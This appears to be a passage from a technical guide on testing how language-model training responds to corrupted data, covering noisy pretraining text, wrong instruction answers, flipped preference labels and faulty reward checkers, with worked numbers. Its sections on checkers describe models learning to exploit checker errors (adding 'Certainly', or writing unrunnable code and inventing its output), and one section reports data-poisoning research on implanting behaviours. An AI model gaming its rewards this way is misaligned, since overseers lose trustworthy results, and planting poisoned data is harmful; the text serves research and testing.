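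Mirylenka and colleagues also tried to predict the sigmoid parameters from four characteristics of a dataset: the numbers of classes, features and rows, and a measure of the data's intrinsic dimension. Their linear models appeared to explain 88% of the variation in maximum accuracy, after adjusting for the number of predictors. But for datasets left out of the fitting, the predicted maximum accuracy was wrong by 0.30 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank could use such characteristics to decide which published comparisons resemble its own case, but it would still have to run the schedule on its own loan table.

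## Perturbing the training data of language models

A language model learns from text, which has no columns for features and labels. Developers usually train one in stages that use data differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of documents. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to written requests. In preference training, it uses pairs of answers to learn which kind people prefer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

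| Stage | Features | Label | Missing value | Typical perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The preceding text | The next token | A deleted passage or document | Mixing in random text |
| Instruction tuning | The request | The example answer | A sentence cut from the request | Replacing right answers with wrong ones |
| Preference training | The request and two answers | The preferred answer | A pair that nobody judged | Swapping the preferred and rejected answers |
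| Reinforcement learning | The request and the model's own answer | The reward | An answer the checker can't read | Rewarding wrong answers or rejecting right ones |

Missing data is harder to see in text than in a table, because a sentence deleted from a request leaves no empty cell. Rewards can also hide missing data, as when the checker gives 0 to an answer cut off at the length limit, the same reward as for a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes such penalties as a form of noise.

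For training done after pretraining, starting "from scratch" at each level of the schedule means starting from the same pretrained model instead of from random weights.

### Pretraining documents

In pretraining, each token is first a label and then a feature for predicting the tokens after it. Changing "Paris" to "Rome" in "The capital of France is Paris" creates one wrong label and puts a wrong word in the context for later predictions.

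*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) describes a small controlled test that mixed fixed shares of random noise, such as 5%, into a public collection of web text. It trained GPT-2 models for 300,000 iterations each and measured their prediction errors on clean text. Random text is probably a mild form of damage, because a model can learn that gibberish follows gibberish without changing its predictions for ordinary sentences. False statements in fluent prose would be harder for a model to separate from the rest of the text.

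Pretraining datasets are far too large to check, so nobody has a clean one. A perturbation level of 5% therefore means 5% on top of an unknown number of existing errors.

### Instruction examples

The tester can damage either the answers or the requests. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) damaged answers by mixing rising shares of altered ones into a clean set of 12,000 filtered examples, 9,000 from one public dataset and 3,000 from another. For one type of damage, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers that followed the request's general format but contradicted its details. A scoring step sent unconvincing answers back for rewriting, which brings the actual strength of the damage closer to the nominal level.

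*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data with a rising share of incorrect answers. With 10% incorrect, performance and safety were much worse than for the original GPT-4o. The paper concludes that serious deterioration begins at 10 to 25% incorrect data. But the effect of the errors should be measured against a model fine-tuned on the same number of correct answers, not against the original model, because fine-tuning on correct answers also changes a model.

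A lower score may also reflect a change in how a model answers. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) fine-tuned an image-and-text model on 100,000 examples, 60% of them corrupted. The model then scored 39.1, but disabling fewer than 1.4% of its parameters raised the score to 57.1. This recovered most of the lost performance, since a model trained on 40,000 clean examples, as many as the corrupted set contained, scored 59.3.

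The length limit for answers can have a similar effect. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026), the untuned model scored badly because its long reasoning often used up the tokens before it gave a number. Its score rose steeply when the limit was raised, while the scores of the tuned models, which stopped early, stayed level. Fine-tuning therefore seemed to help at the lower limit and do harm at the higher one.

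Damaging the requests in training data is like adding errors to features in a table. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) covers this case and also perturbs the test requests. A Qwen 7B model fine-tuned on clean requests scored 72.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but 66.9% when every test request was perturbed. As with tables, a tester needs to keep this drop separate from the effect of damaged training data.

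### A worked example with flipped preferences

Suppose the bank is training a chatbot and has 1,000 pairs of answers, each judged by one person. In 500 pairs, one answer is clearly better, and 95% of people would choose it. In the other 500, the answers are close in quality, and 60% would choose the better one. A flip swaps the preferred and rejected answers.

As with any two-class label, randomly flipping preference labels at rate *f* changes the share favouring the better answer from *p* to (1 − 2*f*)*p* + *f*.

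Many preference methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of a preference, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal the difference in reward between the two answers. The table shows the share of labels favouring the better answer, with the implied reward difference in brackets:

| Labels flipped | Clear comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% (2.94) | 60% (0.41) |
| 10%, at random | 86% (1.82) | 58% (0.32) |
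| 10%, all in close comparisons | 95% (2.94) | 56% (0.24) |
| 30%, at random | 68% (0.75) | 54% (0.16) |
| 30%, all in close comparisons | 95% (2.94) | 48% (−0.08) |

Flipping a label in a close comparison does less harm on average than flipping one at random, because 40% of the labels in close comparisons already favour the worse answer, and flipping those makes them favour the better one. A hundred random flips reduce the number of labels favouring the better answer from 775 to 720, while a hundred flips in close comparisons reduce it only to 755. But concentrating flips in close comparisons can reverse those comparisons much sooner. They lose all their signal when 25% of all labels are flipped this way, compared with 50% for random flips.

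Human annotators disagree most about close comparisons, so a realistic test should flip more of those labels while still flipping some clear ones. As with instance-dependent label noise, the tester can flip each label with probability *c* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*), where *p* is a separate reward model's estimate of the probability that the first response is preferred. With *c* = 0.44, this flips about 18% of the close labels and 2% of the clear ones, or 10% overall. The test set also needs close comparisons, or it will miss most of the damage.

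### What preference experiments found

*CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped 0, 10, 20 and 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and tested on clean pairs. Every method got worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, was highly sensitive to the flips.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose which preference labels to flip based on features of the answers, such as their lengths and the difference in reward. They used a logistic model with random starting weights to compute a flip probability for each pair of answers from these features. They adjusted the model until the desired share of pairs had a probability of at least 0.8, then flipped the labels of those pairs. This rule is systematic but doesn't necessarily target close comparisons.

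They tested six methods on Pythia-1B, a small language model, with two datasets. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs in which the trained model favours the preferred answer. The win rate is how often another language model prefers its answers to those of the model before preference training, with ties counting as half. The results for ordinary DPO, in per cent, were:

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
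|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, accuracy | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| HH_Golden, accuracy | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| HH_Golden, win rate | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |

Accuracy on UltraFeedback fell in the same way for larger models. As the share of flips rose from 20% to 40%, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 73.9% to 65.0% and Mistral-7B from 71.4% to 62.1%.

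Win rate and accuracy can move in opposite directions, so a tester should report both. On UltraFeedback, the win rate recovered when 30% of labels were flipped, while accuracy kept falling. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), one method's accuracy rose slightly with noise while its win rate declined.

The drop from 0 to 10% on the UltraFeedback curve is hard to interpret because it mixes the effect of the flips with a change of dataset. Xu and colleagues report training the 0% models on all 61,100 pairs, but making the flips in a subset of 42,400 from which they had removed pairs with similar quality scores. They filtered the test set in the same way, so it contains few close comparisons. The five runs they average over are five samples of test pairs, not five trained models, so the averages don't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

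Their own method, FA-DPO, still reached 70.8% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped. It estimates flip probabilities with a logistic model, the same kind that created the flips, although FA-DPO's model uses only the length features. The test therefore suits the method, and a run with random flips would show how much FA-DPO depends on finding a pattern in them.

The original labels are also doubtful. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to identify suspicious labels in two public preference datasets and flipped 25% of the labels in one and 20% in the other. Training on the flipped labels gave better results on both, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

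### Wrong rewards at set rates

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker compares each answer with a known solution or runs a program against tests. The checker can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each kind of error its own rate, like the two rows of a transition matrix. The signal factor is again 1 minus the sum of the two rates, and studies of noisy rewards usually call it *J*.

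In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive three outcomes: the model learns if *J* is above zero, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Above zero, noise mainly slows learning. Their programming experiments reproduced the boundary at zero, but *J* did not capture every effect of the noise. Gupta and Joshi report that the final score at *J* = 0.3 was 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

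The share of wrong rewards also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose 20% of its answers are correct. With 40% false positives and 5% false negatives, 33% of the rewards are wrong. Swapping the two rates leaves *J* at 0.55 but lowers the share of wrong rewards to 12%. This share also changes during training as the model's accuracy changes, even though the tester keeps both rates fixed.

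*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested a grid of 25 combinations on programming tasks. These are nine of the highest average test scores reached during training:

| False negatives | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

When both rates are 50%, the reward contains no information, so the score at that setting, 0.781, is a more useful baseline than zero. The least noisy setting did not have the best score, which suggests that differences of about 0.01 are due to chance. All the runs used the same random seed. The table gives only peak scores, so it doesn't show whether performance later collapsed.

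The effect of a perturbation can depend heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped.

A learning method can appear robust to noise because its training data contains less noise than intended. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked training data that earlier work had treated as 100% wrong and found correct answers in it. After they removed the correct answers, models trained on the remaining data performed 8 to 10% worse than models trained on clean data. Methods designed to tolerate noise did no better than the standard method.

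### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

When a tester corrupts a fixed dataset, the corrupted examples stay the same throughout training, but in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new answers and can learn to produce those that the checker wrongly rewards.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with decimal sums, for which a correct checker is easy to write. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for up to 500 steps with different errors in the checker:

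| Error in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives, at 20% or 50% | Mostly slower learning with a similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning with a similar final score |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

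Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The two errors had different effects because a model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word before mostly correct working, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote code it could not run and invented the output.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict the harm. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse final results. A tester should therefore record both error rates throughout training and also score every answer with a correct checker.

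Models don't exploit every systematic error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used weak tests from a real set of programming tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed the score on separate tests by only 0.20.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved with all of them:

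| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward does not depend on whether an answer is right, so *J* is zero and the reward contains no signal. The 21.4 points therefore cannot show that the method recovered a signal from noisy rewards.

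Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, which limits how much each update changes the model, strengthens habits the model already has. One such habit was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, which rose from 65% of answers to more than 90%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised accuracy only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. More frequent code therefore explains at most about half of the improvement, unless code also became more effective.

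Other models mostly did not show such gains. Shao and colleagues saw little improvement or a decline in Llama and OLMo2 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and got the same result with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions, gained only marginally. The paper adds that a mismatched prompt format probably lowered the untuned Qwen model's starting score, so some of that model's gain may come from recovering from the mismatch.

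The test problems may also have been in Qwen's pretraining data. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama or OLMo. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the correct one changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

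The cause remains disputed. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain it and reports gains outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of OLMo-2 the same answers and random rewards, but they learned differently. Learning must therefore depend on some property of the model as well as on which answers are rewarded.

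These gains mainly reveal a weakness in the perturbation test. A random reward is a useful control, like the run with 50% flipped labels in the loan protocol. Suppose Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 25 points with a faulty checker, which is 86% of the 29.1 points it gains with correct rewards. Random rewards already give 21.4 points, so the checker adds only 3.6 of the 7.7 points that depend on correct rewards, or 47%. The comparison also needs a second model family and test questions written after pretraining.

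### Share or absolute number?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether it takes proportionally more poisoned documents to implant an unwanted behaviour in a larger model. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three seeds for each set-up. Roughly the same number of poisoned documents worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Fine-tuning experiments showed a similar pattern.

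A likely reason is that the added clean text was unrelated to the implanted behaviour and so did not contradict it. The same can happen with the loan table. Suppose 40 of the 100 applicants from one branch have wrong labels, which is 5% of the 800 training labels. If the bank adds 7,200 correct records from other branches, the share falls to 0.5%, but 40% of that branch's labels are still wrong. Adding correct records from the same branch would lower that 40%.

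The finding about implanted behaviours does not apply to random errors, because similar correct examples contradict these errors and a larger dataset contains more such examples. Percentages are therefore still useful. The tester should report the number of damaged samples, their share of the dataset and their share among similar samples. To compare dataset sizes, the tester needs one series with a constant share and another with a constant number.

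### The cost of a schedule

Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Souly and colleagues mostly used about 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model took around (13/0.6)² ≈ 470 times as much compute as their smallest. Training a model at eleven perturbation levels with five seeds each takes 55 times the compute of a single run.

Experiments with larger models therefore tend to have fewer levels. Xu and colleagues report results for Pythia-1B at five levels, but for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models only at 20% and 40% flips, with no undamaged baseline. Egashira and colleagues tested a range of trigger phrases with only one training run each.

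A tester can save compute by continuing from a partly trained model, as Souly and colleagues did in some experiments. But that model has already learned from undamaged text, so the result may differ from that of a full run. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text weakened the implanted behaviour, so it matters when the damaged text appears in training. Spreading it evenly throughout is the safer default.

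Small models are cheaper to test, but the results may not hold for large ones. A tester who measured the share of poisoned documents needed to harm the smallest of Souly and colleagues' models, then applied that share to the largest, would overestimate the number of documents needed by a factor of about 20. The evidence on faulty rewards is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of 46 training studies used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters.

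When the budget is small, dropping perturbation levels is better than dropping controls. For rewards, a basic design could compare four conditions: a correct checker, a checker with the expected error rates, a checker with twice those rates, and a random reward. With two model families and three seeds, this takes 24 training runs, and each additional method adds another 24.
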